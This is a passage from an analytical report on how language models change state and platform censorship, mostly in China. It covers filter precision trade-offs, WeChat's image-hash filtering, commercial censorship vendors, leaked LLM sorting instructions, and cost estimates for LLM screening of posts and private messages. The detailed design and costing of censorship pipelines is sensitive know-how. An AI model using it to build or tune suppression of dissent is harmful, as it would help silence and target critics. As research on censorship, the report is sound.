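| | Crude filter | Precise filter |
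|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 400 | 30 |
| Organising posts caught, out of 20 | 18 | 19 |
| Complaints removed by mistake | 382 | 11 |
| Complaints left to read, out of 980 | 598 | 969 |

The two filters catch almost the same number of organising posts, but the crude one removes about 21 complaints for each organising post it catches. The lost complaints are unlikely to be random. A list that names a factory where workers once went on strike will remove every later post about unpaid wages there. The ruler could still read 598 complaints and learn nothing about that factory.

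This suggests a first prediction, that better filters will let a regime tolerate more criticism. With a crude filter, the government can stop people from organising only by also blocking much of the information it wants. A precise filter nearly removes that trade-off. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) begins to make this argument. It describes selective censorship as a way for the Chinese government to keep the internet useful for monitoring, and notes that machine learning was already making censorship cheaper and more sophisticated.

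The opposite prediction is that tolerance will decline because rulers will no longer need it. If language models can read private messages and summarise what people are angry about, a government can learn of a corrupt official without letting anyone complain in public. Lorentzen's theory supports this prediction too. In his game, watchdog journalism becomes more attractive when the government has fewer other ways to monitor its officials, so better surveillance would make it less attractive. He argues that watchdog journalism became more attractive in China when market reforms created opportunities for corruption that Party discipline could not handle.

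*A Model of Censorship, Propaganda, and Repression* reaches a similar conclusion from harsher assumptions. In that model, the government limits censorship so that it knows when to spend money on repression. If it could get the same information elsewhere, it would no longer have this reason to hold back.

### Whether organising posts are the real danger

The first prediction holds only if removing the organising posts makes the remaining complaints safe to leave up. The pattern that King and colleagues found suggests that Chinese censors believed roughly this in the early 2010s. In Lorentzen's model, however, nobody publishes a call to protest, and people revolt because the volume of bad news convinces them that enough others are discontented. On this view, leaving up 969 complaints about the same subject could be more dangerous than leaving up 598, even with one fewer call to gather.

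A ruler who accepted Lorentzen's reasoning would use a precise filter to remove organising posts and also to limit the number of visible complaints. He might leave up a few dozen from different places and hide the rest once a subject began to spread. Language models make this easier because an operator could write the limit into the instructions. The ruler would then tolerate more scattered complaints but fewer that many people share.

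The illustration also assumes that the ruler cannot read what the filter removes, which need not be true on a platform. Chinese companies must already keep records of what they delete, and a language model could sort and summarise these for officials. The government would then know the real level of discontent, while the public saw only the permitted amount. Lorentzen's assumption that censorship leaves the ruler as uninformed as everyone else would no longer hold, even if the government opened no private messages.

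In the game, a ruler with that advantage would gain nothing from published complaints, but he would not necessarily ban them. Any limit on complaints low enough to prevent a revolt would serve him equally well, and he might allow some public criticism for other reasons, such as avoiding the anger that obvious censorship causes. The second prediction is therefore stronger as a claim that rulers would lose one reason to tolerate criticism than as a claim that they would stop tolerating it.

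Reading deleted posts also works only while people keep writing them. People whose complaints are always deleted may stop complaining, and the archive of deleted posts will then record fewer problems. A government that wants honest complaints has to leave enough of them up, or answer enough of them, for people to think complaining is worthwhile.

### Private information and public pressure

The second prediction also depends on rulers being able to learn from private information what they now learn from public complaints. Rulers have long had secret sources. According to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (NCUSCR), the political scientist Martin Dimitrov argues in *Dictatorship and Information* that communist regimes have been adept at using the party, state security and internal journalism to assess dissent. Language models could make this work much cheaper. *From Democracies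 to Autocracies* (2026) says AI dramatically reduces the cost and labour of surveillance. That claim is about surveillance in general, and it does not show that any ruler has replaced public complaints with summaries of private ones.

People also adapt to surveillance. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) models individuals who decide whether to say what they think or tone it down to avoid punishment. Members of a private chat would face the same choice once they believed the authorities were reading it. Private messages are most informative while people think they are private, so a government that arrested people for what they wrote there would make later messages less informative.

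*Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024) tested whether private complaints about pollution in China achieve as much as public ones. Government monitors record hourly emissions from 24,620 major polluting plants. Regulators can see the figures in real time, so they already have the information they need to punish violations, yet more than a third of the monitored firms broke the limits in 2019. In the experiment, volunteers complained when particular firms exceeded the limits. Random assignment determined whether they complained privately, to the regulator or the firm, or publicly on Weibo.

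Public complaints reduced later violations by more than 60 percent compared with firms that received no complaints, while private complaints with essentially the same wording reduced them by about 25 percent. When the researchers added ten likes and shares to some of the Weibo posts, which otherwise attracted fewer than one on average, regulators became 40 percent more likely to reply and nearly 65 percent more likely to inspect the site. Buntaine and colleagues conclude that public complaints appear to shift regulators' attention from economic growth towards preventing unrest.

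This is a serious argument against a central government relying on private information alone if it wants local officials to enforce its rules. The regulators in the experiment lacked a reason to act until public attention gave them one. A ruler who read everything in secret would have to supply that pressure himself, by finding and punishing each negligent official. The experiment could not test how well that would work, because the private complaints went to regulators and firms, not national leaders. The central government also encourages complaints about the subject of the experiment, so the result may not apply to criticism the government has not invited.

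Reading citizens' opinions in secret would also not produce the effect that Chen and Xu describe, because citizens discover that they disagree only if they can read one another's opinions. But the government could use surveillance to learn in advance which subjects divide people, then allow discussion of those and block discussion of the ones on which people agree. The second prediction would then hold for shared grievances but not for divisive ones.

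### Companies that pay only for leaving posts up

So far the ruler has been choosing the filter's settings. Under delegated censorship a company chooses them, and it does not benefit when the government learns about a corrupt county official. Because the law punishes it only for what it leaves up, it will delete a post when

p × F > v

where p is the chance that the authorities will object to the post, F is the penalty the company expects if they do, and v is what the post is worth to it in traffic.

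The company may delete much more than the ruler would want. Suppose the penalty F is 500 yuan and the value of a post v is 1 yuan. The company will then delete any post with more than a 1-in-500 chance of getting it into trouble. If the ruler would accept losing up to 20 harmless complaints to stop one organising post, he would want a post removed only if its chance of helping people organise was above about 1 in 21. The company would therefore delete a complaint with a 1-in-100 chance, while the ruler would keep it. These figures are invented, but the gap exists whenever the penalty is large compared with the value of a single post.

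A better model would narrow the gap even if the company's incentives stayed the same. If the model could identify with near certainty the many complaints that don't organise anyone, few posts would fall between the thresholds, and the company would keep more complaints online for the sake of traffic. But much of the company's uncertainty is about how the authorities will react. A model that correctly finds no call to gather in a post about hospital fees still cannot rule out that an official will object to the post next week.

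Liu and colleagues make a similar argument about chatbot companies, which may find it cheaper to restrict criticism broadly than to copy the state's selectivity. They point out that when chatbots refuse to help with plain criticism, the ruler gets less information and the filter is no stronger. The evidence is indirect, because refusing to help write a complaint is different from deleting one. Liu and colleagues also could not tell whether the refusals came from companies' fear of penalties or from other causes, such as the models' training data or safety training for related harms.

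Traffic can also lead a company to remove too little. A complaint that attracts a huge audience has a high v, so the company has more reason to leave it up, which fits Miller's findings about Weibo. But such a complaint is also the most likely to show people that others share their anger. A platform acting in its own interest might delete obscure complaints that would have been useful to the ruler and keep popular ones that he would rather limit.

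The government could correct this by fining companies for excessive deletion, or by promising not to punish those that follow a precise written instruction. Either change would make the first prediction much more plausible, but it would also make companies somewhat less cautious than they are under vague rules. Without such a change, better models will probably reduce the most careless deletions on Chinese platforms, but companies will still remove more complaints than the ruler wants.

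Researchers could test the two predictions by posting complaints on several platforms before and after some of the platforms adopt language models for screening. The complaints would not try to organise anyone. If the first prediction is right, more of them should stay up on the platforms that switch. The second prediction would gain support if fewer stayed up where the state had better access to private messages, especially when the complaints were about grievances that most people share.

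The comparison has to cover the same months on every platform, because tolerance also changes for reasons unrelated to filters. Tai found that Chinese propaganda officials gradually banned fewer news reports and guided more of them in the years up to 2013. Fu and Distelhorst (2017) note that, by most accounts, opportunities for political participation then narrowed under Xi. Both shifts came before instruction-following models were available, so a fall in tolerance on every platform at once would more likely reflect a change in policy than in software.

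## From keyword lists to instructed models: how filtering is automated

Chinese internet companies used software to filter messages long before language models could follow instructions. They began with lists of forbidden words, then added image matching, automatic holds on suspicious posts, and classifiers trained on examples. Each new method caught material the earlier ones missed, but companies rarely dropped the old ones. A large platform now runs several at once and pays people to judge what the software can't.

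### Words on a list

TOM-Skype, a Chinese version of the calling and messaging program Skype, checked chat messages against encrypted lists of terms stored on each user's computer. Jeffrey Knockel, Jedidiah Crandall and Jared Saia decrypted the lists and published an analysis in 2011, giving outsiders an early look inside a keyword filter. The program blocked obscenities and phrases from that year's online calls for a "Jasmine Revolution" in China, including the address of a McDonald's in Chengdu where people were to gather. Other terms, most of them about the demolition of homes in Beijing, made the program report a message without blocking it.

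These lists fit the pattern that King and colleagues found in posts from the same year. The filter stopped people from sharing a meeting place, but only monitored mentions of a grievance that might later lead to a protest.

People could get round a list this specific by describing the restaurant in different words. The list was also stored on users' computers, so anyone who broke the encryption could read it. WeChat, the messaging app owned by Tencent, checks messages on the company's servers, so researchers have to send test messages and see which ones arrive. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, did this with phrases about the "709 crackdown", the mass detention of Chinese human rights lawyers that began in July 2015. Fortune (2017) reported that the blocked messages still appeared on the sender's screen, but nobody else could see them.

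WeChat still appears to block messages by keyword. In September 2025, a live microphone at a military parade in Beijing picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and the chance of living to 150. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) reports that when a WeChat user joked to a colleague about "immortality", the message disappeared from the user's phone and never reached the colleague. Another user tried the same phrase and found that WeChat blocked it automatically.

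### Pictures of words

A keyword filter can't detect the words in a photograph of a page, so people shared banned texts as images. WeChat filtered images differently depending on where they appeared. For Moments, the app's news feed, Citizen Lab's *(Can't) Picture This* (2018) identified two filters. One extracted any text in the image and checked it for sensitive content. The other compared the image with a blacklist and could recognise a listed image even after some changes.

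Private chats are harder to filter because people expect a picture to arrive at once. Citizen Lab's *(Can't) Picture This 2* (2019) worked out how WeChat saved time:

1. WeChat computes a short fingerprint, known as a hash, from the image file and looks it up in an index of forbidden fingerprints.
2. If the fingerprint is in the index, WeChat does not deliver the image.
3. If it is not, the image goes through and joins a queue for automatic analysis of its text and appearance.
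4. If the analysis finds the image sensitive, WeChat adds the fingerprint to the index, and the next attempt to send the same file fails.

The first copy of a new image therefore gets through. A slightly altered copy also gets through, because any change to the file produces a different fingerprint. The later analysis may still recognise the altered picture and block it from then on.

Citizen Lab found that WeChat blacklists more images in group chats than in one-to-one chats. The company has not explained the difference, but it makes sense if the concern is how many people a picture could reach. Citizen Lab's *We Chat, They Watch* (2020) reported that WeChat also analysed images and documents sent between accounts registered outside China, and used the results to extend the filter for users in China.

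All these methods depend on a record of what is already forbidden. Citizen Lab reports in *How WeChat Filters Images for One Billion Users* that the visual filter on Moments compared pictures with a blacklist and did not classify what they showed. A newly drawn cartoon of Xi would therefore match nothing on the blacklist, even if it obviously insulted him.

### Posts held back and posts scored

Websites that published posts to the public could also hold anything suspicious until somebody had looked at it, as most sites did in King and colleagues' 2013 experiment. The researchers set up their own website with commercial Chinese forum software to see what tools a site owner would get. The software offered many ways to hold or block posts, and the vendor's support staff advised hiring two or three censors for every 50,000 users.

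Automatic holding did little to separate protests from other news, and it left the hard decisions to people. Trained classifiers sort posts more finely by scoring how closely each one resembles the forbidden examples, and the company decides what to do at each score level. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), describes a product from the search company Baidu that uses such scores to block a post, slow its spread or queue it for review.

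A company that fears a large fine can set a low threshold for deletion. If the classifier has no examples of a new scandal, the company has to fall back on keywords and human reviewers.

### Censorship tools for sale

Every Chinese company that lets users post has to police their posts, including firms too small to build a classifier. Ryan and colleagues find that this obligation has created a market in which the largest technology companies sell smaller ones the means to comply.

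Tencent sells a service called Tianyu, which checks text, images, audio and video, and also uses it on WeChat. Another Tencent system gives users risk scores and penalises repeated violations more severely. It can also check nicknames, group messages and internal announcements in workplace software. Baidu offers a version of its filter that customers can install on their own servers, which suits state bodies that must keep their data in-house. ByteDance, the third large seller, runs a similar system on Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. Software and human reviewers screen videos before the app recommends them widely, and the app can rank a politically risky video lower without deleting it.

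Smaller firms have also entered the market. Eefung, a company in Changsha, sells government and corporate clients early warnings about what people are discussing on social media. It advertises that one of its tools makes writing public opinion reports more than ten times as efficient.

Much of this information comes from the vendors, whose product pages are good evidence that a tool is on sale but weak evidence that it works. Not all of these tools are mainly political. Baidu's platform covers pornography, abusive advertising and disgusting images along with "prohibited content". A small gaming company may buy it chiefly to keep pornography out of its chat rooms, and also get a political filter it might never have built.

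The market could also reduce the differences that researchers have repeatedly found between Chinese companies' lists of forbidden terms. If thousands of small firms rent their filters from a few vendors, the firms will more often delete the same posts. Vendors would then strongly influence the amount of over-removal. Their customers pay the fines, so vendors will probably find it easier to sell filters that delete too much than filters that miss forbidden posts.

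### What companies still hire people to do

ASPI also examined about 100 job advertisements from 2025 for content reviewers. Most asked for little more than a bachelor's degree, basic computer skills and the ability to follow detailed guidelines. The most common salary was 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month (about $420 to $840), less than the average in large Chinese cities. But employers also wanted "political acumen" and a strong sense of what was becoming news. Some wanted knowledge of anime or online novels, and some wanted Uyghur or Tibetan.

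Reviewers in these jobs decide cases that are too ambiguous for the software, such as satire and coded references. In many advertisements, the job also included improving the software by reporting its mistakes, including harmless posts it had flagged and new slang it had missed. Managers, who typically earned 10,000 to 20,000 yuan a month, were supposed to turn those reports into changes to the system. The reviewers in effect supply training examples that would let the next version do more of their work.

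Ryan and colleagues conclude that AI now does much of the work of online censorship in China but still depends on human judgement. The advertisements are better evidence of that dependence than of how much AI does. They show that companies were still hiring in 2025, and for which skills, but not whether they were hiring fewer reviewers than five years earlier or what share of deletions a person saw. The occupation had not become small by 2025, when the Open Technology Fund, an American organisation that supports work against internet censorship, counted more than 3,000 recruitment firms supplying such workers.

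### Rules in ordinary words

With each of the older methods, someone has to translate what officials want into a form the software can use, whether a list of phrases, a blacklist of images or several thousand labelled posts. This translation causes most of the delay and many of the mistakes, because no list of words captures even a simple idea like "mockery of the leader's remarks about living to 150". An instruction-following model removes most of this translation, and a new rule applies to the next post it reads.

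The model can also consider a post as a whole. A keyword filter for "immortality" blocks both a joke about Xi and a question about a folk tale, but a model can use the surrounding words to tell them apart. It can also recognise a joke that mentions neither Xi nor immortality. A rule can therefore depend on a post's purpose, as Weibo's order about the taxi strike did.

Platforms had reason to want rules that describe a banned idea before they had software that could apply them well. *Leaked files reveal China is using AI to erase history of Tiananmen* (Xiao, 2025) describes hundreds of pages of censorship documents that the Australian broadcaster ABC obtained. The documents cover images that allude to the 1989 photograph of a man standing in front of a column of tanks. A banana next to a row of four apples could trigger the filter. An image blacklist can't list every arrangement of one object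 facing several others, but an employee can describe the idea in a sentence, and a model that handles images can look for it.

Such a rule would also flag many harmless posts involving fruit, and some protests would still surprise the censors. In late 2022, people demonstrating against Covid restrictions held up blank sheets of paper. The pictures contained no text to extract, and paper itself was not forbidden. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, cites these protests as a case where the government was slow to respond. Someone could have told an instructed model about the blank sheets in a minute, but only after understanding what they meant. Similarly, a model trained before the 2025 parade would have no information about Xi's conversation with Putin, and might classify a remark about living to 150 as one about health.

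The delay therefore comes from noticing that something has become sensitive rather than from building the filter. Spotting such changes is roughly the skill that the job advertisements call political acumen. A model may still apply the rule incorrectly, and repression may make correct filtering harder by driving people into coded language.

### Instructions found on an open server

The most detailed public evidence that somebody in China has used language models in this way comes from a database left without a password. Charles Rollet described it in *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine* (TechCrunch, March 2025). A security researcher who writes the newsletter NetAskari had found the database on a server hosted by Baidu. It held about 133,000 items, the latest from December 2024, and instructions for a language model to sort them.

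According to Rollet, the instructions gave the highest priority to sensitive material about politics, society and the military, including pollution, food safety scandals, financial fraud and labour disputes. This material also included political satire, and specifically historical analogies about current political figures. The items included a business owner's complaint about police officers shaking down entrepreneurs and an account of poor villages where only old people and children remained.

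In China Media Project's *China's AI Content Dragnet* (2025), Alex Colville analysed a small part of the same data and found 38 categories, many of them ordinary, such as sport and culture. Three had the highest priority: military affairs, current politics and "social developments", which covers social problems, disputes over people's livelihoods and emergencies. When Colville gave the instructions and a news article to a public Chinese chatbot, it returned one of the categories, so applying them did not require a specially trained model. The sorting was imperfect, and articles about officials sentenced for corruption appeared under both politics and social developments.

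Nobody has established who made the dataset. Many organisations rent space on Baidu's servers, and Rollet points out that the data's presence there does not implicate the company. China Media Project could not confirm a link to Baidu, though parts of its article treat the dataset as Baidu's. Global Voices, an international network of writers and translators, also describes the exact origin as unknown. It is also unclear whether anyone put the finished system into use or whether the state had asked for it.

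The purpose is a little clearer because, according to the instructions, the sorting is for "public opinion monitoring services". The China Media Project traces this industry to 2007, when news spread online that a brick kiln in Shanxi province had held more than 400 migrant workers, some of them children, in conditions close to slavery. Public anger grew faster than censors could contain it. State media, universities and private firms then began selling reports on what people were saying online, and by 2013 local governments made up 57 percent of the clients. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) describes a large for-profit industry that has since adopted generative AI and begun influencing opinion as well as measuring it.

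These instructions appear to be for monitoring complaints rather than deleting them. If so, they fit the idea that officials want to read complaints and that a model can find and sort them. If they were deletion orders, they would count against the prediction that a Chinese censor will leave most complaints about services online, since food safety and labour disputes are among the top priorities. A client could also use the same labels for both purposes. A post marked as a labour dispute could be included in a weekly summary for a county leader, deleted, or both.

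### A vague law and a model to interpret it

Keyword lists are of little use when the rule itself is unclear, as with China's Ethnic Unity Law, in force since 1 July 2026. The law requires platforms to delete and report content that undermines ethnic unity. Amnesty International's *China* (2026) warns that the law could further criminalise promoting minority languages or documenting human rights abuses. A keyword list could miss a post praising a school that teaches in Tibetan, because the post may not contain any suspicious words.

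Lopez and Ottinger (2026) note in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* that since March 2020, regulations have required platforms to police content that "undermines ethnic unity". They expect AI to help enforce the new ethnic unity law by detecting violations, learning minority languages from data the state provides, and producing both approved material and intelligence on people the state wants to watch. They consider detection weaker than most observers assume. The models they tested still wrote hate speech on request in Kazakh and Mongolian.

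That test measured what chatbots refuse to write, not how well they label other people's posts. But it suggests the same conclusion as the job advertisements ASPI cited, in which companies sought people who could read Uyghur and Tibetan.

A platform could copy the law's phrase into its instructions and let the model decide what the phrase covers. That would be quick, and the company wouldn't have to write a definition that an official might later find too narrow. But whether the Tibetan school counts as a threat to ethnic unity would then depend on associations the model learned in training, whereas an employee had to choose each term when companies wrote their own lists. A different model, or the next version of the same one, might reach the opposite decision.

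### Filters sold to other governments

Some of the censorship technology China exports has little to do with reading posts. *The Internet Coup* (2025), by the research group InterSecLab, analyses leaked files from Geedge Networks, a company founded in 2018 by Fang Binxing, who is often called the father of the Great Firewall. InterSecLab worked with journalists, Amnesty International and other groups. They spent almost a year on about 100,000 documents, according to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025). *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* (Tong and Cai, 2025) reports that the files show Geedge's technology in use in Ethiopia, Pakistan, Myanmar and Kazakhstan.

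Geedge's equipment sits in the network and inspects connections. It can block a website or detect that someone is using a VPN. According to Law's summary of the findings, AI looks for unusual patterns in the traffic and flags suspicious users or connections. Human analysts then review the alerts and adjust the system's sensitivity. Chinese platforms divide the work between software and people in the same way, but Geedge's software analyses how people connect and what they connect to, and encryption hides most of what they write from it.

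Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues (2026), in *Geedge Cases*, extracted 6.9 million web domains from the leak and tested which ones were blocked in China, Pakistan, Myanmar and Algeria. They found 298,955 blocked domains that were missing from both lists researchers normally use to measure censorship. A domain's appearance in the files did not mean that Geedge had blocked it, since the leak contains few blocklists. But some files, including lists of VPN servers, clearly targeted circumvention. A document about a mobile network in the Chinese city of Quanzhou describes rules that allow some domains and deny others, including gambling sites and fraudulent apps.

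Although these systems use pattern recognition, they still rely heavily on lists. A foreign government can use them to make content harder to reach across the whole country, but not to delete a call to gather while leaving up a complaint about hospital fees. To be that selective, a government needs access to the text, either through platforms that obey it or by collecting what people post publicly.

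Russia has tried the second approach. In February 2023, Reuters reported that a body under the Russian internet regulator, Roskomnadzor, had launched a system called Oculus to search online images and videos for illegal content. Its targets included calls for unlawful mass gatherings, "extremism" and "LGBT propaganda". This mixture fits the looser prediction for Russia, where the authorities have censored more than attempts to organise. Oculus recognises images, symbols and text in pictures, so it belongs with the trained classifiers and image filters. A system like this can find a post on a foreign platform but can't take it down, so its results are most useful for demanding removal or prosecuting the author.

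### A school district in Iowa

The simplest documented use of a chatbot for censorship took place in the US state of Iowa. Senate File 496, a state law passed in 2023, barred school libraries from holding books that describe or depict a sex act. Staff who repeatedly broke the rule could face professional discipline. The Mason City school district had to check its shelves before the new school year, and its assistant superintendent, Bridgette Exman, said it was not feasible to read every book.

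Staff first compiled a list of books often challenged elsewhere and dropped those challenged for reasons other than sex. For each remaining title, they asked ChatGPT whether the book contained a description or depiction of a sex act. They removed the 19 books for which it answered yes, including Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*, and *Friday Night Lights*, a work of journalism about high school football.

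This was government censorship in the sense used here, because a state law compelled it. Its purpose was to keep sexual material from children rather than to protect legislators from criticism, so it was not the kind of political control that concerns Chinese censors. But the mechanism is familiar. The legislature set a broad prohibition, penalized leaving books on the shelves but not removing too many, and left the decisions to people who had little time and a lot to lose.

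ChatGPT was also not reading the books, but answering from what it had learned about them in training. When the magazine Popular Science asked it a differently worded question about the same 19 titles, it described only four as containing explicit or sexual content. Mason City's officials could have noticed the problem by asking twice. But the law gave them no reason to look for books they had removed by mistake, and a yes from the chatbot gave them something to cite if anyone asked how they had decided.

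## What models do to the cost and scale of censorship

The New York Times publishes roughly 120,000 words a day. A fast reader, at 300 words a minute, would need six hours and forty minutes to read them. In 2023, processing the same text with GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, cost about $7.20, and the cheaper model behind ChatGPT could do it for about $0.36. The price has fallen since. But platforms were already using software to read everything, so a language model mainly saves them the work of dealing with a filter's mistakes.

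### The price of reading

Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text that in English averages about three-quarters of a word, so 120,000 words come to about 160,000 tokens. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* listed its GPT-5.6 Luna model at $0.20 per million input tokens. Reading the newspaper with it would cost about 3 cents. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna* describes the model as designed for "cost-sensitive, high-volume workloads", and screening posts is one of those. The table adds prices from DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*, Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

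| Model | Price per million input tokens | Cost of reading 120,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | $0.20 | 3 cents |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.22 to $0.44 | 4 to 7 cents |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | $1 | 16 cents |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | $8 | $1.28 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | $10 | $1.60 |

The cheap option costs about 90 percent less than in 2023, and even the most expensive model in the table costs less than a quarter of what GPT-4 did. At salaries advertised in 2025, a Chinese content reviewer would cost about $16 to $32 for the same reading, so GPT-4 was already cheaper than a human reviewer in 2023.

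Prices can change quickly in either direction. OpenAI cut Luna's price by about 80 percent three weeks after launch, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), partly because cheap Chinese open-weight models were putting pressure on American companies. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has raised the price of V4 Flash, which it once offered at $0.14, and also charges double during office hours in Beijing.

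A censor cannot always wait for cheaper hours or for OpenAI's half-price rate for batch processing. In *The Velocity of Censorship*, Zhu, Phipps and colleagues (2013) followed about 3,500 Weibo users who often wrote about sensitive subjects, checking their accounts every minute. Almost 30 percent of the deletions came within half an hour of posting.

### Mistakes on a platform with 100 million posts

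Weibo carried about 100 million posts a day in 2012. The following example borrows that figure, but the other numbers in it are invented. Suppose the censor wants to remove 10,000 of the day's posts, which are the filter's targets. The number of posts the filter flags is

posts flagged = c × T + f × (N − T)

where N is the number of posts, T is the number of targets, c is the share of targets that the filter catches, and f is the false-positive rate, the share of harmless posts that it flags by mistake.

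Suppose a filter screens 100 million posts, of which 10,000 are targets. If it catches 95 percent of the targets and has a false-positive rate of 1 percent, it flags 9,500 targets and 999,900 harmless posts. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged posts is a target, because harmless posts so outnumber targets that even a small error rate produces many mistakes. If the false-positive rate is 0.01 percent, the filter flags about 19,500 posts, and about half of them are targets.

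At ten seconds per flagged post, reviewers would need about 350 eight-hour shifts to check the day's output from the first filter and 7 to check the second's. At the advertised Chinese salaries, a shift costs roughly $19 to $38 in wages.

The model's fees depend on the length of the instruction as well as the posts. Suppose the instruction is 1,500 tokens long, the average post 100 and the verdict 10. OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal price for text its servers have recently processed, which would include an instruction sent repeatedly. With that discount, Luna would cost $62 per million posts, or $6,200 for the day, and nearly half of that would be for processing the instruction. Without it, the day's bill would be about $33,000.

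The table compares four ways of screening the same posts. For simplicity, it assumes that the keyword list also catches 95 percent of the targets, which is generous, and costs almost nothing to run.

| Method | False-positive rate | Posts flagged | Review shifts | Model fees per day | Reviewers' wages per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 1% | 1,009,400 | 350 | none | $6,700–13,400 |
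| Model reads everything | 1% | 1,009,400 | 350 | $6,200 | $6,700–13,400 |
| Model reads everything | 0.01% | 19,499 | 7 | $6,200 | $130–260 |
| Keyword list, then model | 0.01% | about 19,000 | 7 | $63 | $130–260 |

The saving comes from the model's lower error rate, which removes 343 of the 350 shifts. A model that made as many mistakes as the keyword list would save nothing and add its own fees. Comparing the model with reading every post by hand, which would take nearly 35,000 shifts at ten seconds a post, would exaggerate the saving, because no large platform was doing that before language models arrived.

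The last row is the cheapest because the model reads only the posts the list has flagged, but this sacrifices some accuracy. The model misses any call to gather that contains none of the listed words, and if it recognises 95 percent of the targets it is given, the two stages together catch about 9,000 instead of 9,500. The harmless posts that the list flags also resemble targets more than ordinary posts do, so clearing 99 percent of them is harder than the table suggests.

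Whether a model costs less than human reviewers also depends on how fast the reviewers work. For the Reuters report *At Sina Weibo's censorship hub, China's Little Brothers cleanse online chatter*, Li and Rajagopalan (2013) interviewed four former censors, who said each worker had to get through at least 3,000 posts an hour. That pace leaves at most 1.2 seconds for each post, and reviewers who rush make more mistakes. But they would need only 42 shifts to review the million flagged posts, at a cost of $800 to $1,600. A model that read every post would then cost several times more than the people it replaced.

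A company could also avoid paying reviewers by deleting everything the filter flags. If the filter wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless posts, someone who posts something harmless every day would lose a post about every three months. At 0.01 percent, they would lose one about every 27 years. A more accurate filter therefore reduces reviewers' work and also makes it practical to do without them. But the lower rate is a demanding assumption, since it allows only one mistake in every 10,000 harmless posts.

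### Where cheap reading extends censorship

Small platforms probably save the most relative to their size. The vendor in King and colleagues' study recommended two or three censors for a forum with 50,000 users. If each user posted once a day, Luna could screen everything for about $3 a day, much less than one reviewer's daily wage. Somebody would still have to write the instruction and answer to the authorities, but the owner could do both.

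Speech has become cheap to monitor too. OpenAI's standard price for transcribing recorded speech is $0.0045 a minute, or 27 cents an hour, and a model can then screen the transcript like any other post. Live translation costs about $2 an hour. A platform that could not find reviewers who knew a minority language might use a model to translate posts for the reviewers it has. This works only if the model handles the language well, which is less certain for Kazakh or Tibetan than for English.

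Private messages are harder to screen because there are so many of them. Suppose a messaging app carries 10 billion a day, a hundred times the number of posts in the example. Sending each message to Luna separately, at 20 tokens a message and with the same instruction, would cost around $460,000 a day. The company could greatly reduce this by putting many messages into one request and asking Luna to report only the suspicious ones. But a false-positive rate of 0.01 percent would now produce a million false alarms a day, and checking them would again take about 350 shifts. A government that extends screening to private chats could use up everything it saved on public posts.

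Li and Rajagopalan's former censors also said that about 40 people worked on an average day, but about 100 worked around the clock during the fall of the politician Bo Xilai. A company can rent more computing power for a few days more easily than it can hire and train sixty people. But DeepSeek allows only 2,500 simultaneous requests to V4 Flash, about twice the average load of a platform with 100 million posts a day if each request took a second. A large platform would probably run the model on its own machines, and would have to keep some spare for emergencies.

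### What people still have to do

Someone must decide what is forbidden, and a longer list of rules makes more work for everyone who applies it. In *Read and delete*, an interview by the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), a former Weibo censor recalled that the company's list of sensitive words had grown from about 2,000 to more than 10,000 in a couple of years. "McDonald's" and "combo No.3" were added in 2011, when people used them as code for planned protests, and stayed on the list until the end of 2012, which the former censor blamed on slowness and caution. CPJ could not verify the account, but it illustrates how a list can accumulate false positives long after the danger has passed.

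A model given written instructions would distinguish a post about lunch from a call to protest. But the managers who left "McDonald's" on the list had little reason to remove it, and they would have just as little reason to shorten a model's instructions. They would also still have to interpret officials' orders and guess which ones had lapsed. About ten managers in Beijing made these broad decisions for Weibo, so a model would save little labour on them.

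Ambiguous posts remain expensive to review because a better filter clears the easy cases and leaves reviewers with the hard ones. If each of the 19,500 posts flagged by the better filter took a minute to judge instead of ten seconds, reviewing them would take about 41 shifts, still far fewer than 350 but nearly six times the estimate in the table. The remaining reviewers might also need higher pay, since the work would demand more political knowledge.

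Models are least likely to reduce the police work involved in censorship. The former Weibo employee said that staff compiled deleted posts into a "big form", which went to the company's headquarters and then to the Beijing police. The police sometimes ordered further deletions, and the employee said they also used the information to harass people. A model can compile such a form in seconds and include far more names. But visiting, questioning and prosecuting each person still takes as many officers as before, so a longer list means more work for the police.

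### Reviewers and the security budget

Nobody has published a reliable count of China's censors over time. Reuters put the number at tens of thousands in 2013, across traditional media and the internet. Former censors told Reuters that Weibo had about 150 censors at its Tianjin office, and a source separately gave the Committee to Protect Journalists the same figure. That source had also heard from friends still at the company that the number had since declined. This secondhand report describes a period before instruction-following models, so other software or lighter traffic could explain the decline.

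The same source recalled that Weibo had planned to computerise more of the work but found it too expensive compared with manual labour. Censors earned about 3,000 yuan a month, so a system had to be very cheap to be worth buying. A model would now be cheaper than manual labour, at least if it only reread flagged posts. Companies may have cut their staff as a result, though they were still hiring reviewers in 2025.

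State spending is easier to find but harder to interpret. China's spending on preventing unrest, which it calls "stability maintenance", has exceeded its military spending in some years since 2009. Law cites an estimate by Taiwan's Institute for National Defence and Security Research that stability maintenance cost 1,331.7 billion yuan in 2019, compared with an official military budget of 1,189.9 billion. A chart accompanying an article by the China Youth Daily journalist Zhu (2025) puts planned public security spending for 2025 at 1,545 billion yuan, about 5 percent of the general public budget.

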